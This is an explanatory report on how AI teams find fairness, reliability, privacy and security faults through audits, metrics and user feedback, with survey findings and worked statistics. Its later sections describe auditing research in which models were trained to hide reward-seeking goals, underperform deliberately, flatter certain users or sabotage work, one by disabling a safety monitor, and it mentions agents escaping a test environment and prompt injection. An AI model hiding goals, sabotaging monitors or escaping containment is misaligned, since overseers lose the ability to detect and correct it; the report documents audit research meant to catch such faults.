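# How AI practitioners find trustworthiness problems in their systems: audits, metrics and user feedback

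## What counts as a trustworthiness issue, and who looks for it?

People who build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems spend part of their time looking for faults in them. A model that screens loan applications may refuse good applicants from one ethnic group more often than from another, and a chatbot may give one customer's address to the next. Most AI models learn their behaviour from data, so a team cannot find such faults just by reading the code. Instead, teams mainly audit the system, which means examining it according to a plan, compute metrics, which are numbers calculated from its outputs by a fixed rule, and learn from the people who use it. Even so, teams often learn of serious faults only after release, because users ran into them. This is partly because of who looks for faults, what they look for, and what they could find at each point in a system's life.

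### Practitioners

An AI practitioner is anyone, in any role, on a team that develops or runs an AI product. This deliberately broad definition follows *Trustworthy AI in practice* (Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues, 2024), which questioned 34 such people. *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) interviewed mostly technical staff, including machine-learning engineers, data scientists and a specialist in graphics chips. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) also included people in marketing operations and customer support. The broad definition matters here because the person who reads complaints may well notice a fault before the person who trained the model does.

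Looking for faults is now a dedicated job for some practitioners. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners. In the early studies, many participants had never tested a model for fairness, and those who had often did so because of a public incident or on their own initiative. Studies published after 2023 more often describe in-house testing procedures and specialist jobs such as responsible-AI engineer. Most of this evidence is testimony, since 106 of the studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so it is better evidence of what practitioners say they do than of how many faults they catch.

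### What they look for

The best-known definition of trustworthy AI comes from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group that the European Union set up. It says that a trustworthy system should comply with all applicable laws, respect ethical principles and values, and be robust, both technically and in its social setting. The group considered all three requirements necessary and none sufficient on its own. For example, a loan model could comply with every law and still be untrustworthy because it fails on unusual applications.

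Those three words are too general to test, so organisations break them down into properties, and their lists differ. The European guidelines have seven requirements, including human oversight and the well-being of society and the environment. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, also has seven entries but leaves out those two, with "valid and reliable" as the base for the rest. Wang and colleagues use nine attributes. They count security as part of robustness and include scalability, which is more a business concern than a source of harm. Baldassarre and colleagues use four: transparency, fairness, security and privacy. Some of these differences are only in the labels, but a team that works down a checklist will tend to look for what is on it, so the choice of list can leave faults that nobody on the team thinks to look for.

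The properties that matter most for finding faults are fairness, reliability, privacy, security and transparency. A trustworthiness issue is any behaviour or property of a system that makes it unfair, unreliable, harmful to privacy, insecure or opaque. Real cases make this more concrete:

- Fairness: Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, used the average default rate of an applicant's college as an input to a lending model. Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white ones to lose out as a result, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The company settled, so these remain allegations.
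- Transparency: the same company allegedly sent refused applicants inaccurate notices, which kept them from understanding their own creditworthiness.
- Reliability: Wang and colleagues cite an evaluation of a widely used hospital system for spotting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed most cases and often raised false alarms.
- Privacy: Baldassarre and colleagues mention a chatbot that leaked information about its users.
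- Security: an attacker hides an instruction in a document, and a chatbot that reads the document obeys it. This is prompt injection, one of the failures that developers do not anticipate, according to Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*

### Preventing, discovering and fixing

Baldassarre and colleagues asked practitioners separately how they prevent, discover and address trustworthiness issues. Balancing the training data before building anything is an example of prevention. Discovery happens when somebody learns that a fault exists, and any repair comes later. Half of the 34 participants reported that they did not fix an issue after finding it.

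Even a willing team may know that something is wrong without knowing what to change. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, imagine an engineer whose smile detector has a higher false negative rate for women, meaning that it misses more of their smiles. She adds pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague notices that a hiring model rates women as less suitable than men, so he too adds data on women. His model doesn't improve, because it learned from human ratings of candidates and the problem was in the ratings themselves.

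Suppose a loan model's "yes" means "this person will repay". A false positive is then a loan to someone who defaults, and a false negative is a refusal to someone who would have repaid. The lender loses money directly on a false positive, but a false negative mostly harms the applicant, and the lender may never learn of it.

### What a team can discover at each stage

An AI system's life cycle starts before there is any data. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) first consider whether an AI system would improve on the existing arrangement, and then how to turn a business need into something a model can predict.

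Next the team gathers data, and may discover that people are missing from it or that the labels, the "right answers" from which the model will learn, measure the wrong thing. Suresh and Guttag give the example of ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, of which about 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Labels in police data may record arrests when the designer wanted to measure crimes. The Massachusetts allegations against Earnest included a labelling fault of this kind, that it trained its models on arbitrary human decisions. Examining the data can reveal these problems early, but the model has not yet made any decisions to check.

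During training, the team compares several versions of a model on cases it has set aside, and may find that none works well for everyone. Suresh and Guttag give the example of medicine, where a condition can progress differently in men and women, so a single model for all patients may fit one group badly.

The next stage is offline evaluation, which tests the system on prepared cases before any user meets it. Most metrics come from this stage, where a team can measure error rates and compare them between groups. The results are estimates, and a confidence interval gives a range that expresses their uncertainty. If the test were repeated many times, a stated share of the ranges computed this way, usually 95%, would contain the true value. If a model errs on 10 of 100 cases, the 95% interval for its error rate runs from about 6% to 17%. With 1,000 errors in 10,000 cases, it shrinks to between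 9.4% and 10.6%. A lender with only a few dozen test cases from a minority group can therefore conclude very little about how the model treats that group.

Products that produce text pose a different problem, because a question can have many good answers and no answer key covers them all. Many teams use an LLM judge, a large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots) that grades another model's outputs. This is fast and cheap, but Park and colleagues warn that models are still unreliable at deciding whether an output is harmful in context, and that automated testers can share the blind spots of the systems they test. Having a person check the grades may help less than expected, since the auditors in their study often accepted an AI agent's assessments with little change.

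After offline evaluation, a cautious team releases the system in stages, starting with a small share of users. It may run an A/B test, giving some users the new version and others the old one, then comparing their behaviour. This can show how people respond to the system, which no prepared test contains. Suresh and Guttag describe risk scores in criminal justice, which a judge may interpret in ways the designers never modelled. A loan officer could do the same with a credit score.

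Monitoring begins once a system is in real use, and it can reveal declining performance, unplanned uses and attacks. NIST held three workshops on monitoring and reviewed 87 papers. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), gives several reasons why tests before release fall short. Controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The same input can produce different outputs on different occasions. Some models can detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use. Suresh and Guttag also point out that the people a model is used on after release may not resemble the people in its test data.

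Monitoring may not catch what earlier tests missed, because the correct answers, which the team had in its test set, are often late, expensive to obtain or unavailable once the system is in use. A lender, for example, waits years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Responsibility for monitoring is also unsettled. Participants in the NIST workshops were still asking who should monitor a system and who should fix the problems found.

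### The three methods on a loan model

Suppose that a lender's model marks down applicants from certain colleges, and that nobody on the team has noticed.

An auditor could submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the college and see whether the answers differ. The auditor would need access to the model and either a suspicion about colleges or a plan broad enough to include them. An auditor who varied only income and age could miss the fault.

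How much access an auditor needs depends on what they want to know. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits of 1,650 small models, each with a known gap between its average predictions for two groups. A second neural network acted as the auditor and estimated the gap from 4 to 100 queries. More queries and a larger auditing network improved the estimates more than access to the model's inner workings did. Inside access was decisive, however, when the task was to catch a developer who passes off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another. These were toy models with five inputs each, so the result is at best suggestive for a real lender. Still, it fits the common-sense view that an auditor can learn a good deal from outside if the answers are genuine.

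To compute a metric, the team needs past applications labelled with whether the applicant repaid and, if it wants to compare groups, which group the applicant belonged to. It could then find that the model wrongly refuses one group more often. The metric would not show that colleges were the cause, and the team could not compute it for a group that the lender never recorded.

Feedback requires no plan or labels, but it depends on users noticing that something is wrong and saying so. An applicant whose refusal letter gives a false reason can complain, and the complaint may alert the lender to a fault that no one had thought of. But applicants see only their own decisions, so one who is refused has little reason to suspect the model unless she knows that a similar person from another college got the loan. Many people who notice a problem stay silent. Participants in the NIST workshops expected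 users to ignore pop-up surveys, or only unhappy users to answer them. Rao and colleagues cite research noting that people may not report problems if reporting is a burden or if they do not know that they can.

### The senses of "audit"

The word "audit" causes more confusion than "metric" or "feedback" because people use it for several activities. In Baldassarre and colleagues' survey, it includes checks on human labelling and scoring. For example, a second loan officer at a lender might regrade a sample of the applications used to train a model. Such an audit examines human judgement and can take place before a model exists.

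More often an audit is an examination of the system itself, by the company that makes it or by outsiders. Kim and colleagues note that internal auditors may have a conflict of interest, while outsiders may lack access to critical data. They use "audit" mainly for a check on a system's results after release and "assurance" for a broader review that also covers how the team built it, though they acknowledge that other researchers call both audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for examining the leading AI companies, requires auditors to be independent third parties, free from commercial and political influence. Park and colleagues use "audit" to mean testing a system with varied inputs to find failures, which experts or ordinary users can do.

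In all these activities, someone plans an examination of a system, its data or its human labelling, either to find faults or to test for a suspected one. The activities differ widely in what they can find. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, there was only one outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues recount that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and that they could not query the main model involved.

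## Which methods do practitioners say they use?

Since at least 2019, researchers have asked teams how they look for faults in their AI systems. Practitioners mostly say they compute metrics and listen to users. Few say they attack their own systems to see what breaks, and for fairness in particular, many describe no fixed method. Their answers need careful interpretation, because a team can use a method faithfully and still miss important faults.

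### Metrics, feedback and input features

Baldassarre and colleagues asked 34 practitioners which strategies they use to discover trustworthiness issues. Of these, 23 filled in a questionnaire and 11 answered the same questions in video interviews. The questionnaire listed strategies from the researchers' earlier literature review. The three that participants used most often were computing metrics, learning from user feedback, and examining the model's input features, which are the facts about each case that the model takes into account.

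Examining input features takes little effort, and a team can do it before release. The student lender in Massachusetts could have done it by noticing the college default rate among its inputs and asking whom it might disadvantage. In this study, user feedback meant only a form on which users can report the system's misbehaviour, so it excluded anything a team might infer from what users do, such as giving up halfway through a task.

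The least used strategy was generating adversarial samples, which are inputs designed to make the model fail. This leaves a gap, because metrics cover only the cases in the test set and complaints arrive only after a fault has affected someone. Adversarial samples are one of the few ways to find an unexpected failure before a user does. Checks on human labelling, the kind of audit Baldassarre and colleagues had in mind, were also on the list but not in the top three.

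It is a little surprising that user feedback ranked so high, because a project has no ordinary users to complain about it until it reaches production, and 19 of the 34 said that only 1% to 30% of the projects they develop ever do.

A larger survey covered only systems already in use. In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) questioned 91 practitioners in 11 countries, and 77% said they monitor their systems after release. Of all 91, 47% said they use automated techniques, 19% manual ones, 9% user feedback and 2% a mixture. These shares add up to 77%, so each person who monitors was counted once.

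The two studies counted differently, so the finding that only 9% rely on user feedback may not contradict the earlier result. Participants in the 2024 study could report several strategies, so a team that runs automatic alerts and also reads its complaints would have counted under both, whereas Naveed and colleagues would have counted it under only one. Most likely, many teams use feedback as a supplement and few depend on it.

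Practitioners told Naveed and colleagues that they mainly use automated monitoring to track model performance, response time, use of computing resources and drift (changes over time in the data a system receives). Only a small portion monitored fairness. Of the problems they reported in live systems, 38% concerned the quality of the model's outputs, 25% slow responses, 11% security and privacy, and 8% fairness. Those shares may reflect how often each problem happens, but they must also reflect what the teams were measuring, because a biased refusal usually doesn't set off an alert the way a slow response does.

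Even drift gets less attention than its large technical literature would suggest. Several engineers interviewed by Wang and colleagues skip drift detection and retrain their models at intervals. One retrains a recommendation system every week because the available metrics sometimes miss drift and at other times signal drift that doesn't affect the model. Another, who works on detecting fake documents, retrains after finding 50 new high-quality fakes. Retraining this way is a reasonable way to keep a model current, but it can fix a fault without anyone learning that the fault existed or whom it harmed.

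Some of the same engineers first release a new model to fewer than 5% of users and withdraw it if business results are poor. This will catch a model that drives customers away, but would probably miss one that treats a small group badly without hurting overall business results.

Product managers, who decide what a product should do and when it ships, report even less testing. In the *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) survey of their use of generative AI, 30.0% said they conduct fairness or bias testing and 25.4% said they audit the tools. About 80% had adopted at least one "responsible AI" practice, but the list of practices included taking a training course, which 42.6% had done and which does not find faults by itself.

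### Fairness

The usual baseline for fairness is Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*. They interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 major companies, then surveyed 267 people to see how common the interviewees' experiences were. Earlier survey answers determined which questions a person saw later, so many of the percentages describe only part of the 267. The table converts these percentages into approximate numbers of people.

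| What respondents reported | Who answered | Share | People, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their team had found potential fairness issues | 63% of the 267, about 168 people | 49% | 82 |
| They suspected issues that the team had not detected | Those whose team had found none, about 86 people | 80% | 69 |
| Their team has fairness metrics | 26% of the 267, about 69 people | 23% | 16 |
| Their team runs automated fairness tests | The same 26% | 20% | 14 |
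| Their team often discovered serious issues only after deployment | Number not stated | 51% | Unknown |

The last three rows give the share of people who rated the statement at least "very" accurate. In the second row, 55% of people whose teams had found no issues thought that undetected issues "probably" or "definitely" existed.

The interviews help explain why so many problems came to light late. Teams often said they worked on fairness in response to particular customer complaints, although the same teams looked for security risks in advance. One engineer working on image classification said that "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". A researcher on a chatbot team pointed out that its user studies had 8 or 10 participants at a time, too few to represent everyone who would use the product.

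Some teams did find faults before release. One group working on automatic image captions met to discuss what might go wrong, then built a test set that included those cases. Testing showed that the system often labelled pictures of female doctors as nurses, and the team traced the error to imbalances in its training data. The method caught this error because someone had thought of gender beforehand. The same team learned from customers that its system routinely misidentified major celebrities from certain countries, and struggled to correct this because nobody on the team knew what those celebrities looked like.

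More recent interviews suggest that many practitioners still have no set way of checking for fairness. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI projects in 23 countries. Asked for an example of a fairness concern, half described problems with data, such as a face-recognition system that did badly on Black people in Ecuador because its training data came from the United States. Only three or four talked about testing a model. One had given a chatbot versions of the same query for Christian and Muslim users, and would call it fair if the results were equal.

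Later in the interviews, the researchers asked about techniques for promoting fairness. Many participants had none, and some said they just looked at the data. A few were unsure what "fairness" meant. One participant had never heard of fairness in this context, and another thought a model was fair if its accuracy was above 80%.

Part of the reason is that many practitioners give fairness low priority. Wang and colleagues had their 15 interviewees rate the importance of each quality from 1 to 5. All of them gave correctness a 4 or 5, while 10 gave fairness a 1 or 2. An engineer working on financial fraud did consider fairness important, because the company could face legal action if women received lower credit scores than men with similar financial histories. In the 2019 survey, 36% of respondents said their team did not prioritise fairness at all, and 21% said it did so "a lot" or "a great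 deal".

### Issues that teams find and leave

In the study by Baldassarre and colleagues, 12 of the 34 participants said their team had dealt with an issue after finding it, and 5 said a third party had. The other 17, half of the participants, did not fix what they found.

The reasons come from an even smaller group, since the table of obstacles contains only 12 answers, some of them blank. Seven people said the solution would have taken too long, and six said it would probably have made the system perform worse, for instance by lowering its accuracy. Five cited the human effort required, five the lack of a tool to automate the repair, and four the cost. Nobody said the team had no idea what to do. Baldassarre and colleagues take this last result as good news, and it may be, but the teams' ideas might not have worked. In Suresh and Guttag's hiring example, the engineer tried adding more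 data on women, and it failed.

The participants then rated hypothetical tools for addressing trustworthiness issues. They most wanted one that would help them monitor a model after its release. They considered a tool for auditing a system after the fact among the least useful. Because the question was about addressing issues, these ratings do not show that practitioners think audits are a poor way to discover issues.

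Baldassarre and colleagues suggest that people saw little point in after-the-fact audits because by then it is too late to worry about trustworthiness. That is hard to reconcile with the popularity of monitoring, the top choice, which also happens after release. The study can't settle why, but perhaps people expect monitoring to give an early warning with little extra work, whereas they expect an audit to produce a report on past failures that someone then has to deal with.

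However, monitoring takes more work than that hope suggests. Practitioners complained to Naveed and colleagues about false alarms, the difficulty of choosing alert thresholds, and the work of connecting monitoring tools to existing systems. When asked what they most wanted improved, they most often chose automatic set-up of the monitors.

### What these answers can show

Most of these researchers found participants through people they knew. Baldassarre and colleagues emailed their contacts and asked them to pass the invitation on. They wanted people with at least basic knowledge of trustworthy AI or experience of dealing with it, so their sample probably makes good practice look more common than it is. Holstein and colleagues deliberately approached teams whose products had received bad press for unfairness, so their interviewees had probably seen more fairness issues than most and cared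 more about them. But many people declined to be interviewed because they feared their company's identity would leak, and those people may have had worse experiences.

Boufaied and colleagues' invitations asked for experience with AI projects and did not mention fairness, so they did not attract only people interested in it. This may be one reason their participants seem less well informed.

The samples are also small. If the 34 people in the 2024 study had been a random sample of practitioners, the 95% confidence interval for the share who left an issue unfixed would be about 34% to 66%. For the share who blamed lack of time (7 of 12), it would be about 32% to 81%. The sample was not random, so the true uncertainty is larger by an amount that can't be calculated.

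Larger surveys exist, but they are not always more useful. Deng and colleagues cite one of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, which found that companies struggle to put published guidelines into practice. Executives can report that kind of difficulty, but they are less likely to know whether an engineer compared error rates between groups.

Another weakness is in how researchers interpret free-text answers. Two members of Baldassarre's team independently labelled 23 quotations by theme, and their Cohen's kappa was only 0.259, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues reached 0.76 on their interviews. Boufaied and colleagues did not calculate an agreement score, which is normal for their style of analysis but gives readers one less way to check it.

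The low kappa is a good reason to be cautious about the themes Baldassarre and colleagues drew from participants' remarks. It does not affect the ranking of strategies or the count of unfixed issues, because participants chose those answers from a list, so nobody had to interpret them.

A more serious problem is that practitioners and researchers may mean different things by the same method. Baldassarre and colleagues' examples of fairness metrics include demographic parity, which compares how often each group gets a favourable outcome, and accuracy. Suppose a loan model is right about 92% of applicants from a group that makes up 90% of the total, and about 72% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 90%. A team that computes only this number can truthfully say that it uses metrics, but it will miss the 20-point gap between the groups.

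Whether a practitioner counts as testing for fairness can also depend on the question asked. The participant who compared a chatbot's answers for Christian and Muslim users had carried out a simple fairness test. Yet Boufaied and colleagues report that no one they interviewed from the thirteenth participant onwards, including this one, had a formal technique for promoting fairness.

Even accurate answers about which methods practitioners use would not show how well those methods work. A team cannot report the faults it missed, so it cannot say what share it found. Observing people at work gives some idea. Deng and colleagues describe one study in which data scientists put too much trust in charts meant to explain a model, and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour. In another, practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what each one measured. In a survey,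 both groups would have said they used a recognised method.

In the monitoring survey, about 75% of the people who monitored their systems had encountered problems in live use, compared with roughly half (about 9 of 19) of those who did not. It is hard to tell from this difference whether monitoring helped teams find problems. Monitoring may have revealed problems that would otherwise have stayed hidden, but it is just as possible that teams started monitoring because they already had problems, or that teams with larger and more complicated systems both monitor more and have more problems.

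In the same survey, 44% of respondents said they usually need one or two days to identify and fix a problem, and about 40% said they need three days or more. These figures cover only problems that somebody noticed, so a fault that has gone undetected for two years does not affect them.

People have an incentive to exaggerate how carefully they test, but much less of one to exaggerate their failures. Their admissions of failure are therefore more believable than their claims about good practice. About half of the 2019 respondents said that their teams often found serious fairness issues only after deployment, and half of the 2024 participants said that an issue went unfixed. The exact percentages still depend on who took part.

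### Why 2019 and 2024 do not make a trend

The two best-known studies covered different kinds of metrics, so comparing them doesn't show whether practice has improved. In 2019, Holstein and colleagues asked about metrics for fairness, and only about 16 people out of 69 said that their team had them. In 2024, Baldassarre and colleagues asked about metrics for trustworthiness issues of any kind, and these were among the most popular ways to discover issues. A team that tracks only overall accuracy should answer "no" to the first question and could well answer "yes" to the second. Fairness was also the principle that the 2024 participants had met least often in their projects, with 13 mentions against 20 for privacy.

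The two studies also drew on different groups. The 2019 question about metrics went to about a quarter of the respondents, while everyone in the 2024 study answered the question about strategies. Holstein and colleagues recruited by emailing contacts at more than 40 companies and advertising in online machine learning communities. Baldassarre and colleagues recruited through their own network, and about a third of their participants worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees. Any of these factors could account for a difference between the two sets of results.

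Oldfield (2024), in *Technical challenges and perception does AI have a PR issue?*, ran the 2019 survey again, which allows a fairer comparison because the questions were the same. Deng and colleagues report that a larger share of the new respondents saw fairness as an important concern. Oldfield read this as a sign that practitioners were giving it more priority, but acknowledged that the sampling and design differed from the original.

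Deng and colleagues also mention a study by Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. The practitioners felt that people in general had come to treat AI ethics as more important. Because the participants were the same both times, this is better evidence of a shift than a comparison between separate surveys. But the shift is in attitudes, and a team can care more about fairness without getting better at testing for it.

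## How does an audit look for problems, and how often does it find them?

Researchers measure how often audits find faults by building a known fault into a system, giving it to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and counting how often they find it. In one large test from 2026, AI auditors that could only chat with a faulty model identified the fault in about a third of attempts, and the best tool raised this to 58%. Human auditors have done better, but only in a few small trials. The results depend on what the auditors can see and where they think to look, and in most audits both are settled before anyone runs a test.

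### The stages of an internal audit

The best-known plan for an audit inside a company comes from *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020). Outsiders tended to audit products after release, when people had already been harmed. Raji and colleagues wanted companies to audit their products before launch, and borrowed methods from aerospace, medicine and finance. They illustrate the plan with two invented projects, a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile and a tool that screens for child abuse.

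The auditors first set the scope. They ask what the product is for, whom it could affect and which of the company's principles apply, and they look at how similar products have been used. They hardly work with the system itself at this stage.

Next the auditors list possible harms using failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering technique in which people ask how each part of a design could fail and what would happen if it did. A false positive from the abuse tool could separate a family, and a false negative could leave a child in danger. Even the photo booth, which looks harmless by comparison, could exclude autistic people or people from cultures with different norms about smiling. The auditors also interview the engineers, because decisions that each made sense to one team can cause problems when combined.

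The auditors then collect documents, such as a datasheet on where the training data came from and a model card on how the model performs for different groups. Some of these will be missing, and they may have to write them. In the photo-booth example, the datasheet shows that about 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under, which is a good reason to test the booth on older people.

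The auditors now begin testing the system, taking the most serious risks on their list first. They try inputs chosen to make it fail, then rate each risk by how likely the failure is and how much harm it would do.

After testing, they judge whether the product meets their starting principles. This can be the hardest part, because there is usually no pass mark. If the booth misses 4% of men's smiles and 7% of women's, someone has to decide whether that gap is small enough. Raji and colleagues suggest that the photo-booth company could retrain its model on more varied faces and let customers choose whether to use the feature, while the abuse tool might have to be delayed or cancelled. The final report combines the test results, the documents and a plan for repairs, so that others can later reconstruct the decisions.

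As with any checklist, a harm that nobody listed will probably go untested. Including people from affected groups helps, and asking ordinary users to search for faults may also help. Raji and colleagues' examples are hypothetical, so they can't show how many faults the process would catch.

Real audits sometimes examine little more than documents. European Union law requires the largest online platforms to have an independent audit every year. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The auditors followed a standard whose techniques come from financial auditing, such as inspecting records and interviewing managers. These techniques suit financial records, but a company's account of its algorithm can be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite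 research on TikTok accounts that had never commented on a video. For 34% of the videos shown to these accounts, TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos".

### Matched pairs

An auditor can run a matched-pair test by submitting two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's college. If the answers differ consistently, the college is the cause, because nothing else changed. Researchers tested human employers this way long before they tested AI, by sending out similar job applications under different names.

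One pair proves little about a language model, because its answers vary. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) gives an idea of how much repetition a serious test needs. Facchini asked language models to act as venture investors and decide whether to fund a startup and how much to invest. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's gender, origin and university varied. Half of the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half less prestigious universities in the same countries. Each model was given each of the 216 founder profiles 25 times, or 5,400 calls per model. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave founders from the elite universities €16,950 more on average than the other founders.

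A founder's origin is harder to isolate than their university. An auditor can replace one university with another, but signalling origin usually means changing the founder's name, which may also suggest age or social class. Facchini used six names for each origin and did not check whether people would read them as intended. The models' responses differed between individual names by more than chance would explain, so for questions about origin, the 5,400 calls are better treated as evidence about 36 names.

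The result also depends on what the auditor measures. Facchini cites a study in which language models avoided ranking women and minority founders last, but were no more likely to pick them as winners. An audit that looked only at the bottom of the rankings would have missed the second finding. A difference is also not always unfair, and Facchini does not claim that the preference for elite universities is unfair, since it might be economically justified.

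### Auditing the labels

The usual way to audit human labelling is to have two people label the same cases independently and see how far they agree.

Suppose two people each read 200 comments and mark the toxic ones. Each marks 40, and they agree on 170 of the 200, or 85%. That sounds good, but they would often agree even if they marked comments at random. Both would choose "toxic" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the comments and "not toxic" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.68 of them. Cohen's kappa shows how far the labellers got from chance towards perfect agreement:

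kappa = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.53

So the labellers got a little over halfway. The counts behind the 85% are less reassuring than the percentage itself. Both labellers marked the same 25 comments as toxic, and each marked 15 more that the other thought were fine. They therefore disagreed about 30 of the 55 comments that at least one of them marked as toxic.

Raw agreement is even more misleading when toxic comments are rare. If each person marked 20 of 1,000 comments as toxic and they agreed on 98% of all the comments, kappa would be only 0.49.

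When kappa is low, the auditor reads the disputed comments to find the cause, which may be vague instructions, a careless labeller or comments that really are ambiguous. A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are right. Suppose ten of the 200 comments are harmless but written in a dialect neither labeller knows well, and both labellers switch from marking them harmless to marking them toxic. They still agree on 170 comments, but kappa rises from 0.53 to 0.60. A model trained on these labels would learn to treat that dialect as toxic, even though the labels scored better in the audit.

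The hiring model in Suresh and Guttag's example could have had this kind of fault if everyone who rated the candidates undervalued women in the same way. Adding a third labeller with the same bias would not help. An auditor could instead bring in people who know the dialect, or test the labellers with matched pairs, giving some of them a CV with a man's name and others the same CV with a woman's name.

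### Automated auditors

Faults in a chatbot may appear only after several turns of conversation, and human testers can hold only so many conversations. AI companies therefore use language models as auditors. Anthropic released Petri, a widely used tool for this, in October 2025. It has used Petri to assess each of its Claude models since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic later handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see the results as neutral.

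Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains the process with an example. Someone writes a short scenario about a user who is starting a manic episode and wants support for destructive plans. One language model, the auditor, plays the user. It also writes the background instructions for the model being tested, called the target, and makes up the results of any software tools the target tries to use. The auditor might begin with a message from someone who has been awake for two days and wants to empty their savings and drive to Nevada that night.

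If the target urges caution, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try something milder, such as asking for help with a spontaneous road trip. The target has no memory of the first attempt. Afterwards, an LLM judge reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on qualities such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily). The judge cites specific messages to justify each score. It also scores the audit itself, for example on how realistic the scenario was.

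The current version, Petri 3.0, lets researchers adjust the auditor and the target separately. It also works with Bloom, another Anthropic tool, which examines a single behaviour in more depth.

Petri's scores are more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether one model is safe. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) notes that the absolute numbers depend on the mix of scenarios, which is largely arbitrary. The scores can also depend on what background material the auditor receives, according to *Audit tools of the trade* (2026). Version 2.0 came with 181 scenarios, but someone still had to think of them, so an automated audit can have the same gaps as Raji and colleagues' list of harms.

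### Audits with a planted fault

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the first well-known test of this kind on a language model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from the automated grader used in its training, even where the grader was wrong, and to hide this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three could examine its internals and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only query the model and did not find the goal.

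Four teams are too few to prove that access made the difference, but a later game gave similar evidence. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report that auditors who could only query models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed.

AI agents can repeat a test as often as researchers like, while human teams are hard to recruit and can't repeat a test once they know the answer. In 2025, Anthropic built an agent that held hundreds of probing conversations at once and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

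Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger test with 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some flattered users or invented citations. Others gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it, and all had further training not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation, and one correct guess counted as success.

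With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using another model to write varied texts for the target to continue. Tools that read the target's internals helped less. This seems to conflict with the 2025 result, but none of these tools gave the agent the training data, and interpreting a model's internals may be harder for an AI agent than for a team of specialists.

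How the fault got into the model mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of the easiest group of models, which had learned their faults from documents, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned them from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. A company auditing a new model does not know which group its faults resemble.

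The agent often failed even when it had the evidence it needed. One model became steadily more peppy as a conversation went on, and summaries of Petri's transcripts described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. Overall, the agent did slightly worse with Petri's summaries (30.9%) than without them. It spent much of its effort on possible problems that Petri had flagged and asked fewer questions of its own.

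Real audits may succeed less often than these rates suggest. Ten guesses are generous, and auditors in these games know that there is probably something to find. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted faults may be easier to detect than ones that arise naturally. But their agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might do better. Every model in the test had a planted fault, so the results don't show how often the agent would report a fault in a sound model.

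In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign versions. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur changed it so that it detected nothing. The researchers ran Petri on all five models with about 700 scenarios. One researcher then had two hours to review the results, and he classified all five models correctly.

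Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had flagged most of the incriminating conversations individually, but they barely affected an average over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the worst scores, which any team that uses automated audits could routinely do with little effort. However, the test involved only one reviewer and five models, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

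### How long a finding lasts

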